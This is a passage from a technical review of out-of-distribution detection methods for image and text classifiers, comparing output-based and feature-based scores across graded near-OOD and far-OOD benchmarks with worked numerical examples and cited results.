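The paper concludes that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a classifier. This seems right for levels 0 to 8, where the lowest correlation between any two levels is 0.787, but it does not hold for the hardest classes. The correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.376, and even the median level is a poor guide to level 10. A team that expects close lookalikes of known classes should test on them directly.

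Galil and colleagues draw this conclusion only for a fixed score, so it does not conflict with their results for ODIN or entropy. A team can use a few levels to choose a classifier but still need all eleven to decide whether to replace the softmax response.

A classifier's accuracy on the known classes is the best predictor of detection performance at most levels, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 from level 0 to level 8, but it is a much weaker predictor at levels 9 and 10. At level 10, the best predictor is how well the softmax response separates the classifier's correct answers from its errors.

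The best training method also depended on the difficulty level. Knowledge distillation, in which a classifier learns to imitate another's outputs, brought the largest improvement at most levels above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at level 3 and below. The OOD classes also come from ImageNet-21k, which complicates the comparison because a pretrained classifier has already seen them. In the draft, Galil and colleagues reported that pretraining on larger datasets made detection worse at high levels, and they attributed this to the earlier exposure. In the published study, they describe pretraining on ImageNet-21k as an improvement.

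### Graded tests outside the ImageNet levels

Other researchers have graded difficulty by properties that do not depend on the detector. Every detector then gets the same inputs at each level, so if a detector does worse at one level, it does worse on a fixed subgroup of inputs.

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, based difficulty on closeness in meaning. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, recognizes 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and campsites. The easiest OOD set contains photographs of house numbers, and four sets of intermediate difficulty contain ImageNet objects. For two further sets, they decided by hand which object and scene classes fit a known scene. A picture of a bed, for example, fits "bedroom", and they argue that a detector should not have to reject it.

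OODL trains a separate one-class detector on the network's internal features. It scored 99.81% on house numbers, against 94.79% for the softmax response, and it also scored higher on all four intermediate sets. It scored lower on the two hand-labelled sets, with 67.49% and 68.43% against 69.56% and 69.83%. OODL's mean over the seven sets is still 4.2 points higher.

However, the hand-labelled sets were the hardest only for OODL, and the softmax response did better on them than on the intermediate sets. Recalcati and colleagues also suspect that some of the labels in these sets match the classifier's biases and so reward its mistakes, which would favour scores that use its outputs. Raw logits beat the softmax response on all seven sets here, although they made detection worse for most of the ImageNet classifiers. Only one classifier was tested, so this result may be specific to that network.

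*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" level at the hard end of the scale, where known and unknown inputs share as many features as possible. For instance, both may show the same face with different expressions. Many detectors that learn without class labels do well on near-OOD and far-OOD benchmarks, which contain much less of this overlap.

How hard an anomaly is to detect differs from how much harm it could do to people who rely on the detector. In *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024) graded anomalies by practical risk. In skin images, the levels rise from benign growths to precancerous ones to cancers. In factory images, they rise from easily repaired defects to costly ones. For novelty detection, the levels are based on closeness to one dog breed, with other breeds closest, followed by cats, birds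 and flowers.

Most detectors did better at higher levels, where the anomalies matter most. Between neighbouring low levels, some detectors, including PNI and OCR-GAN, did worse as severity rose, though the figures for individual levels are only in a chart. Differences between datasets were larger and don't show in the averages. PNI had the best mean AUROC of the conventional detectors, at 87.17% compared with 83.35% for IGD, but on the dog pictures PNI scored 77.20% and IGD 95.02%.

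Cao and colleagues also found that the conventional detectors' scores track the size of a defect more closely than its consequences. On one set of factory images, PNI gave the more severe of two images the higher anomaly score 88.75% of the time when severity was defined by the defect's area, but 78.91% of the time when it was defined by risk. A small but serious defect, such as a severed wire, can therefore get a low anomaly score.

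In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can control difficulty directly by setting the size of a fault. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and then introduced faults partway through each flight. One fault multiplies every change in the lander's state. A detector called PEDM reached an AUROC of 60.8% with a multiplier of 1.15 and 92.7% with a multiplier of 2.2. "Severity" here means the size of the fault, so higher severity makes detection easier, the opposite of the ImageNet levels. The published sweep covers only one detector, so it cannot show whether the order of detectors changes with severity.

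The ranking of the detectors changed with the type of fault. PEDM, which predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action, had the highest mean AUROC over nine faults, 87.4%. A detector that summarizes recent changes in the state came second with 83.9%, but it was the best of the eight detectors on three faults. A third, which detects unusual states, had a mean of 73.0% but was the best on two faults, including an engine control that gets stuck.

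PEDM was also slow to raise an alarm. On the multiplier fault at its largest setting, it took 297 of the 334 remaining time steps on average. The second-placed detector took 27, and its AUROC was only 2.8 points lower. Part of the delay comes from PEDM's high threshold, which is the highest score it gave to any of a set of normal flights.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) tests a detector for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The detector's overall AUROC is 94.5%, compared with 81.8% for a nearest-neighbour baseline trained without OOD examples. At its working threshold, it flagged every camera change but only 61% of changes in object layout, its lowest rate for any type of change. Layout changes also led to the fewest failures, 27.5% of runs compared with 77.5% for camera changes. This pattern can't be seen from the AUROC or the detection rates alone.

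### Text and language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that near-OOD inputs are also hard to detect in text, but they give less evidence on whether detectors change rank. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tests detectors that keep a language model to its intended subject. It uses text from other datasets as far-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs, it holds out some topics or intents from the same dataset, so that the style stays the same. Near-OOD detection was much harder, though a larger, nine-billion-parameter model did better. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses a language model to choose held-out classes that are either similar or dissimilar in theme to the remaining ones.

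A graded test is of little use unless the results for each grade are published. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for classifying text, such as requests to a bank. The paper defines four grades of OOD text, from classes in the same category as a known one to random letters. Its experiments mix equal shares of three grades, leaving out the one closest to the known classes, and report one OOD score per dataset.

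That score, F1, combines the share of OOD texts the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Adding OOD examples to the training data lowered F1 on three of the four datasets and raised it on the fourth, from 76.1% to 78.2%. The combined figure cannot show whether the extra examples helped with plausible requests or only with gibberish. The distinction matters because the library's ordinary detector sets its threshold using gibberish, and a third of the OOD test inputs are also gibberish.

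Text length can make detection look easier than it is. In Saghir (2026), *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, a distance-based score detected spam messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but matching the lengths of the spam and ordinary messages reduced the AUROC to 53.0%. On hate speech of matched length, a distance score reached only 44.4%, so it ranked the OOD texts as slightly more normal than the in-distribution ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 64.4% from the same features, so the features did contain useful information.

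The groups differ in spread as well as position. A group's average squared distance from the in-distribution centre equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the group's squared spread. If in-distribution texts have a spread of 10, their average squared distance is 100. An OOD group whose centre is 3 away and whose spread is 8 has an average of 9 + 64 = 73, so it scores as more typical on a distance measure. Saghir found distant centres and tighter spread in the OOD groups that scored as more typical than in-distribution texts. Equalizing the spread improved detection on some tasks and worsened it on others.

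Detectors of false or unsupported output from language models solve a different problem, but their results can also vary by group. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides such outputs on a set of trivia questions into two types, "Ghost" and "Flickering". Its detector has an AUROC of 73% overall, with 71% on Ghost cases and 97% on Flickering cases.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares two ways of detecting unsupported details in the commands that a language-model agent sends to other software. The newer detector, Latent Critic, beat the older approach of using a separate model as a judge at every difficulty level: 92.6% to 89.6% on commands with one parameter, 97.1% to 88.0% on those with two, and 97.8% to 96.0% on those with three or more. The number of parameters was meant to measure difficulty, but both detectors did best on commands with three or more.

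## Scores taken from the classifier's outputs

Two scores computed from the same K outputs can rank inputs differently. The softmax response depends on how far the top class is ahead of the others. The outputs before softmax, called logits, also have an overall level, which is often higher for familiar pictures. Softmax removes this level, and a detector that uses it can do better than the softmax response on far-OOD inputs but worse on near-OOD ones.

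### Maximum logit, energy and entropy

For an input with logits z₁, …, z_K and softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_K, three common alternatives to the softmax response are:

maximum logit = max(z₁, …, z_K)

negative energy = log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

negative entropy = p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K

The signs make each score higher for inputs that look in-distribution. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with many classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score.

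Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Logits of (10, 4, 2) and (5, −1, −3) therefore give the same softmax response, 0.997, and the same entropy, but the maximum logit and negative energy are both 5 lower for the second input.

Liu and colleagues show how the first two scores relate to the softmax response:

negative energy = maximum logit − log(softmax response)

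When the top classes have similar logits, the softmax response is lower, so negative energy is further above the maximum logit. For example, an input with two logits of 9 and no other high ones has a negative energy of about 9.7, compared with about 9 for an input whose only high logit is 9.

Entropy also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability. If the top class has a probability of 0.7 and one other class has 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. If 300 other classes share the 0.3 equally, it is 2.32. The softmax response is 0.7 in both cases. Switching to entropy therefore makes the detector more likely to flag inputs whose remaining probability is spread over many classes, and less likely to flag those where it falls mostly on one. This could explain why entropy had a negative median effect at three of the harder ImageNet levels, but nobody has tested this.

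### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize three moth species. It then receives four pictures: a clear example of one of those species, a less clear example, a moth of another species that resembles two of the three, and a leaf.

| Input | Logits | Softmax response | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known moth, clear | (10, 4, 2) | 0.997 | 10 | 10.00 |
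| Known moth, less clear | (9, 7, 1) | 0.881 | 9 | 9.13 |
| Unknown moth (near-OOD) | (9.5, 9, 1) | 0.622 | 9.5 | 9.97 |
| Leaf (far-OOD) | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |

The softmax response ranks the unknown moth below both known moths, so its near-OOD AUROC is 100%. It ranks the leaf above the less clear of the two known moths, because the leaf has no close second class, so its far-OOD AUROC is 50%. The maximum logit has a near-OOD AUROC of 50% and a far-OOD AUROC of 100%.

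If two thirds of the OOD inputs are leaves, switching to the maximum logit raises the overall AUROC from 67% to 83%. But AUROC on unknown moths falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level.

Entropy ranks the four inputs in the same order as the softmax response, and energy ranks them in the same order as the maximum logit. But energy can do even worse on lookalikes. If the unknown moth's second logit were 9.4 instead of 9, its negative energy would be 10.14, higher than either known moth's, and near-OOD AUROC would be 0%.

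The example assumes that a leaf produces lower logits than a moth, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so adding the same amount to all of a picture's logits does not change the loss. Training on this loss raises the correct class's logit, which is why Liu and colleagues argue that it lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs, but it also pushes the other logits down by the same total amount. Whether familiar pictures end up with a higher overall level therefore depends on the network and its training, which is one reason to expect different results from different models.

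The assumption does hold for a pair of pictures from Liu and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 picture and a house-number photograph have softmax responses of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

### Dropout sampling

Dropout sampling scores an input by the entropy of its average probabilities over several randomly altered runs of the classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard way to split this quantity for any set of sampled models:

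entropy of the average = average entropy of the runs + disagreement between the runs

The entropy of the average prediction can be the same whether every run gives an uncertain prediction or the runs give confident but conflicting ones. If every run gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and none of it comes from disagreement. If half of the runs give (0.99, 0.01) and the other half give (0.01, 0.99), the entropy is still 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.64 of it.

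If the runs mostly agree, dropout adds little to ordinary entropy. This fits the small difference that Galil and colleagues measured between the two, although they did not measure how much the runs disagreed.

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement is the wrong quantity for OOD detection because it shrinks as the training set grows, even though unknown classes remain just as unknown. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate distribution over its last layer instead of dropout, and found that detection got worse with more training data. The number of classes may also matter, since *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) reports a trade-off for dropout that depends on it.

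### Temperature in ODIN

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes the softmax response in two ways. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. If d_k is the gap between the largest logit and z_k, the score becomes

S_T = 1 / ( exp(−d₁/T) + … + exp(−d_K/T) )

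When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T. Substituting this and keeping only first-order terms gives

S_T ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K · T)

where z_max is the largest logit and z_mean is the average of all K. Since K and T are the same for every input, the ranking depends only on the gap between the largest and the mean logit.

When there are many classes, a single high logit hardly affects the mean. With 1,000 classes, for example, raising the second-highest logit by 5 raises the mean by 0.005. A high temperature therefore removes most of the penalty for having a second logit close to the highest. The score still differs from the maximum logit, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the score. The two scores rank inputs alike only if the mean logit varies little between inputs.

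In the three-species example, a high temperature detects both kinds of OOD input. The gaps between the largest and the mean logit are 4.67 and 3.33 for the known moths and 3.00 for both the unknown moth and the leaf. But this result depends on having so few classes. Suppose the classifier also knows 97 other species, each with a logit of −5 on all four inputs:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
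|---|---|---|
| Softmax response (T = 1) | 100% | 50% |
| Softmax response, very high T | 50% | 100% |
| Maximum logit | 50% | 100% |

Raising the temperature now takes the detector all the way from one pattern to the other.

Liang and colleagues justify a high temperature with the second-order term of the same expansion. At moderate temperatures, an input with uneven gaps scores lower than one with even gaps and the same average. They found that in-distribution pictures tend to have more uneven gaps. A dog picture from CIFAR-10, for instance, had a high logit for "cat" but low ones for "car" and "truck". A high temperature removes this penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case for the maximum logit, noting that ImageNet has many lookalike classes, which split the probability among them.

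The temperatures that worked best in Liang and colleagues' experiments partly fit this account. To create near-OOD inputs, they trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20. The best temperature for these inputs was 1 for all three networks. For photographs from other collections, it was always 1,000, the highest they tried. But the best temperature was also 1 for uniform random noise, which looks nothing like the training classes, so distance from those classes cannot be the only thing that determines it.

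ODIN detectors can behave quite differently depending on the temperature. Galil and colleagues used a temperature of 2 in their ImageNet tests. In the three-species example, a temperature of 2 gives the same ranking as a temperature of 1, and the leaf does not drop below the less clear moth until the temperature is between 8 and 9. Their ODIN results are weak evidence of how it would perform at 1,000.

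### The input perturbation in ODIN

ODIN's second change is to shift every pixel value slightly, by an amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S_T(x))

Here ∇ log S_T(x) lists how fast the log score changes with each pixel value. To first order, the shift has the following effect:

log S_T(x′) ≈ log S_T(x) + ε · (sum of the absolute values in ∇ log S_T(x))

The perturbation raises an input's score more when that score is more sensitive to small pixel changes. It therefore helps detection only if the scores of in-distribution inputs are more sensitive than those of out-of-distribution inputs.

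Suppose a known and an unknown moth both have a gap of 5 between the largest and the mean logit, and the temperature is high. If the gap's sensitivities add up to 2,000 for the known moth and 500 for the unknown one, an ε of 0.001 raises their gaps to 7 and 5.5, and the detector can tell them apart. In a network where these two totals were swapped, the same step would give the unknown moth the larger gap.

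Liang and colleagues measured this sensitivity on networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was higher for in-distribution pictures than for most OOD pictures, even when their softmax scores were equal. The formula does not imply the same result for other networks or pictures.

The best ε varied accordingly. For shrunken ImageNet photographs, it was 0.0014 on one CIFAR-10 network, 0.0011 on a second and 0.0008 on a third. For the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, it was 0.0002 or less on all three networks. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) compared ODIN settings on several ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-152 with an ε of 0.0024 had the highest AUROC, while a ResNeXt with no perturbation had the lowest FPR95.

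ODIN's gains were also much smaller on near-OOD inputs. With a network trained on the 80 CIFAR-100 classes, ODIN reduced the miss rate from 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped ImageNet photographs, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the 20 held-out classes. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and ε separately for each test set, so these figures are close to ODIN's best.

### Do real classifiers follow the example?

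Zhang and colleagues tested the maximum logit and ODIN on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, from replacing the softmax response with each score. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training data | Maximum logit, near | Maximum logit, far | ODIN, near | ODIN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
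| ImageNet-200 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −3.1 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | +0.4 | +4.3 | −1.3 | +4.2 |

ODIN loses on near-OOD and gains on far-OOD with both ImageNet classifiers, as the worked example suggests. The maximum logit shows the same pattern on ImageNet-200, but with far smaller losses than in the example. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit's far-OOD gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet-1K, it gains on both groups. These results are evidence that the pattern occurs, but not that competition between classes causes it, because nobody compared the individual logits of the inputs that changed rank.

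By contrast, *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that the maximum logit did best on near-OOD inputs. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, it was worse at detecting random noise than at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

The energy score can also do worse on inputs that are easy to tell from the training classes. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues found that it raised the mean AUROC over six OOD sets from 90.90% to 91.88%, but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on house numbers. The miss rate improved on all six sets, so an operator with a threshold at 95% acceptance would have gained from using energy on each of them.

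An apparent counterexample in Hendrycks and colleagues is probably a misprint. They report that switching to the maximum logit lowers AUROC from 89% to 79% for an ImageNet classifier tested on images of random black or white pixels. But they also report an FPR95 of 4% for the maximum logit on the same images, which would require an AUROC of at least 91%.

Results on medical images are also mixed. On one benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), ODIN scored higher than the softmax response on near-OOD scans (40.5% vs. 28.1%) but lower on far-OOD scans (93.6% vs. 97.2%). These figures are areas under the precision–recall curve with in-distribution scans as positives, which is also 100% for a perfect ranking. The near-OOD gain came mostly from CT scans, where ODIN scored 68.1% and the softmax response 22.4%. On ATLAS, another near-OOD set, ODIN scored 28.2% and the softmax response 39.9%. With OOD scans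 as positives, ODIN's near-OOD average was 2 points lower than the softmax response's.

### CLIP and similar class names

CLIP's score is the image's similarity to the closest class name. Like the maximum logit, it does not fall when several classes fit almost equally well.

Galil and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that similar class names cause CLIP's weakness on the hardest classes. CLIP's image features might also separate closely related classes poorly, whatever their names. One could test the hypothesis by replacing "monarch butterfly" with a name that does not contain "butterfly", such as the scientific name, and checking whether CLIP detects other butterflies better.

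Applying softmax to the similarities would bring back the competition between classes. Galil and colleagues tried this, along with training a new last layer on CLIP's features. CLIP got better at separating its correct answers from its errors, but its OOD detection became mediocre. They suspect that the scaling in softmax distorts the ranking of known and unknown inputs. They don't report results by difficulty level for these versions, so it is unclear whether softmax helped on the hardest classes.

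### Limits of any output-based score

Each of these scores reduces the logits to one number, which loses information. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), a classifier of handwritten digits labels an input as a 2. The logit for "2" is fairly typical of real 2s, but the combination of all ten logits is less typical, mainly because of those for "0" and "8".

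Even the full set of logits may not be enough. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier of cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have the features of either animal. If the airplane's logits match those of a dog, no score computed from the logits can distinguish the two. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, they found that output-based scores missed more than 60% of OOD inputs on average at 95% acceptance.

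All the output-based scores were close to chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures. Many of these pictures show zebras, so some of the classifiers' confidence is justified. This weakens Li and colleagues' use of them as an example of OOD inputs that classifiers are wrongly confident about.

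## Scores taken from internal features

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from numbers called features, which the earlier layers extract from the picture. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features per picture and ViT-B/16 has 768. Scores based on features can use differences between pictures that the softmax response discards, and they are often very good at flagging pictures unlike anything in the training set. But pictures of an unknown class can have almost the same features as pictures of a known one, and then no score computed from the features will detect them.

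### Distance from the training pictures

The Mahalanobis detector, which benchmark tables list as MDS, measures how far a picture's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. It needs two things from the training pictures: the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. All classes share the same Σ. If h(x) is the feature vector of picture x, the score is

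s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the features vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 in the first direction then adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

The KNN score depends only on the distance to the k-th nearest training picture, where k is chosen in advance, so it requires no assumption about the shape of a class.

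Both detectors easily flag a leaf in a moth survey if its features lie far from those of every known moth, but an unknown moth's features may be close to those of a known one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

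A few unusual training pictures can also make the region around them look familiar to KNN. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme training features were on average closer to near-OOD pictures than to in-distribution ones. They moved each extreme value back to a fixed boundary. With ResNet-50, this lowered KNN's FPR95 by 5.65% on iNaturalist and did not worsen results on Textures. However, they count iNaturalist as near-OOD, as an older version of the benchmark did, so the result provides little evidence about SSB-hard or NINCO.

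The same labels affect what Liu and colleagues report about NNGuide, which combines nearest-neighbour distance with the classifier's confidence. They describe it as better than KNN on near-OOD inputs and worse on far-OOD ones. In Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 results, NNGuide is 9.1 points better than KNN on iNaturalist and 2.3 points worse on Textures, which fits that description. It is also better on the other three sets, so with the current labels it has better near and far averages, and the far average hides the worse result on Textures.

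### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets to show that neither distance nor the softmax response is better in general. Each dataset contains points on a plane from two known classes, plus some OOD points. The softmax response comes from a linear classifier, and the distance score is the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify the known points perfectly.

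In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from the boundary, so the softmax response was higher for every OOD point than for any known point. The softmax response therefore had an AUROC of 0%, while the distance score had an AUROC of 100%.

In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, and the softmax response scored 100%. The distance score reached only 32.5%, well below chance, because the known classes are spread out. An ordinary test point may be some way from the nearest training point, while a few stray training points lie next to the OOD points.

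Distance would lead by 66% to 50% on average over the two datasets, even though it is much worse on the second. The examples prove that either score can fail completely, but they don't show how often this happens with real pictures. Tajwar and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis detector with the softmax response on 16 pairs of real datasets. The Mahalanobis detector did better on 14 pairs with all the training data, but on only 7 with a tenth of it.

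They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. For a network with 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides 5,000 pictures to estimate them from. Their own detector avoids the matrix by averaging the squared distances to stored pictures of each class. It beat the Mahalanobis detector on 10 of the 16 pairs with little data and on 4 of the 16 with all the data.

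### The residual in ViM

The features of training pictures vary mostly within a limited set of directions, which together form the main subspace. ViM splits a new picture's feature vector into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it, called the residual. If r(x) is the length of the residual, the score is equivalent to

s(x) = log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) ) − α · r(x)

The first term is the negative energy. The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits by making the average of α · r(x) over the training images equal to the average maximum logit.

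Suppose a residual of average length lowers a picture's score by 10 points. A leaf whose residual is six times that length loses 60 points, far more than energy scores are likely to differ between pictures. An unknown moth that varies in the same ways as known moths has a residual of ordinary length, so it loses about 10 points, just as they do. Its rank then depends on its energy score, which can be high for lookalikes.

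Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, compared ViM with its residual term alone. On unrelated pictures, such as house numbers, both scored 99.97%. On unknown kinds of plankton, with the same network design, the residual alone scored 90.49%, while ViM, which adds the logits, scored 96.26%.

### Clipping and pruning activations

Activation shaping changes the features before the last layer turns them into logits. The detector then applies an output-based score, usually energy.

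ReAct replaces every feature value above a cap with the cap. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features. A known moth has values of 2, 2, 1 and 1, and a leaf has 6, 0, 0 and 0, so both logits are 6. With a cap of 2, the moth's logit stays at 6 and the leaf's falls to 2. Capping helps when OOD pictures get their high logits from a few extreme values, but it doesn't lower the logit of an unknown moth whose values are also 2, 2, 1 and 1.

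ASH sets the smaller feature values to zero and rescales the rest, using the total of all values before pruning. With ResNet-50, it is one of the strongest detectors that Shin and Kim tested, but it fails on two transformers:

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 76.02 | 85.23 | 73.52 | 86.04 | 76.75 | 86.30 |
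| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 69.26 | 85.69 | 75.64 | 88.23 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 53.21 | 51.56 | 46.47 | 44.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.10 | 79.03 | 92.65 | 75.20 | 91.51 |

ASH is barely better than chance on ViT-B/16 and worse than chance on Swin-T. In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) found the same kind of failure. Across four OOD test sets, a version of ASH averaged 92.94% with BiT, a convolutional network, but 61.38% with a vision transformer.

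A likely reason is that ResNet-50's features are never negative, whereas a transformer's can be positive or negative. A strongly negative value may affect the logits as much as a strongly positive one, but ASH prunes it as if it were small. The total that ASH uses for rescaling can also be close to zero, because positive and negative values cancel.

The Mahalanobis detector is poor with ResNet-50, but with ViT-B/16 it beats the softmax response by 5.5 points on near-OOD inputs. KNN and ViM also beat the softmax response on these inputs with ViT-B/16, by 0.4 and 3.5 points, but do worse than it with ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Whether feature-based scores do worse than the softmax response on near-OOD inputs therefore depends on the model.

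With ResNet-50, ReAct and ASH beat the softmax response on all five ImageNet test sets. ASH does less well on smaller datasets. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 1.0 point below the softmax response on near-OOD inputs and 3.8 points above it on far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, they found that it scored more than 12 points below the softmax response on both kinds of input.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

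Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a repair for near-OOD inputs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one additional distribution to all the training features together, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance to class c = distance to class c − distance to the whole training set

Each class's relative distance is the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances, and the smallest relative distance determines the score. The subtraction removes the effect of directions in which pictures vary the same way in every class.

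For example, suppose one direction separates two moth species, with means of −4 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 within each species. The variance over both species together is then 17. A second direction describes the background and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both species.

| Input | Species direction | Background direction | Distance to nearest class | Relative distance |
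|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known moth, odd background | 4.5 | 3 | 9.25 | −0.94 |
| Unknown moth, ordinary background | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.76 |
| Other object, very odd background | 4 | 6 | 36.00 | −0.94 |

The ordinary distance places the unknown moth closer to the training data than the known moth, and the relative distance corrects this. But the relative distance also gives the unrelated object the same score as the known moth, because that object is unusual only in the direction that the subtraction removes. Using the relative distance can therefore improve detection of near-OOD inputs while worsening it for far-OOD ones.

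Shin and Kim's benchmark results show both effects. The next table gives the change in AUROC, in points, from switching to the relative distance. MDS++ is the Mahalanobis detector with rescaled features.

| Original detector | Classifier | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | ResNet-50 | +21.3 | +12.1 |
| Mahalanobis | Swin-T | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Mahalanobis | ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
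| MDS++ | ResNet-50 | +1.0 | −9.9 |
| MDS++ | Swin-T | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| MDS++ | ViT-B/16 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The large gains come from a detector that had performed very badly. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same improvement for ResNet-50, from 55.44% to 76.99% on near-OOD inputs and from 74.25% to 86.38% on far-OOD inputs. Even so, in Shin and Kim's results, AUROC on Textures fell by 3.2 points while the far-OOD average rose by 12.1.

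Applying the repair to the stronger MDS++ slightly improves near-OOD performance on all three classifiers but worsens far-OOD performance. With ResNet-50, the near-OOD gain is also doubtful because it comes from SSB-hard, where many pictures show known classes. On the clean NINCO, the relative version is 1.6 points worse.

### PLUS, a signal for each class

Shin and Kim designed PLUS, the near-OOD signal that they add to existing detectors, around a difference in features. They argue that far-OOD pictures mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, while near-OOD pictures activate them about as much as known ones do. A near-OOD picture may still have an unusual combination of those features. PLUS looks for such combinations as follows:

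1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the features of the training pictures. This is a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions in a large learned collection, in this case up to 32 out of 6,144.
2. For each class, select the 16 directions with the highest average activation over its training pictures. These directions span a small subspace for that class.
3. Project the features of up to 300 training pictures per class onto the subspace, and compute their mean and covariance there.
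4. For a new picture, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance z within that class's subspace.
5. Standardize z and the existing detector's score on correctly classified validation pictures, with higher values for more unusual pictures, and add them with half weight on z.

The set of 16 directions has to be the same for every picture in a class. Two pictures of the same class activate largely different directions in the autoencoder (the overlap averages about 9% on ViT-B/16), so using a separate set for each picture would not put their scores on a common scale.

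Shin and Kim added z to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet classifiers, and the near-OOD average rose in all 126 combinations. Results improved on SSB-hard every time and on NINCO in all but one case, where they fell by 0.23 points. Far-OOD results improved in 321 of 378 comparisons, and no drop exceeded about 1.8 points.

The 126 confirmations are not independent, because the signal z is the same for all 18 detectors on a given classifier and every comparison uses the same test sets. The same outcome on seven classifiers is still good evidence that the effect is real for ImageNet.

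The size of the gain depends heavily on the test set. With MDS++ on ViT-B/16, PLUS gains 1.2 points on the near-OOD average and loses 1.0 on the far-OOD average. The table breaks these averages down and adds ResNet-50:

| Test set | ViT-B/16, MDS++ | ViT-B/16, with PLUS | ResNet-50, MDS++ | ResNet-50, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.56 | 74.59 | 66.42 | 72.41 |
| NINCO (near) | 87.19 | 87.58 | 82.99 | 84.05 |
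| iNaturalist (far) | 96.19 | 95.63 | 94.91 | 95.73 |
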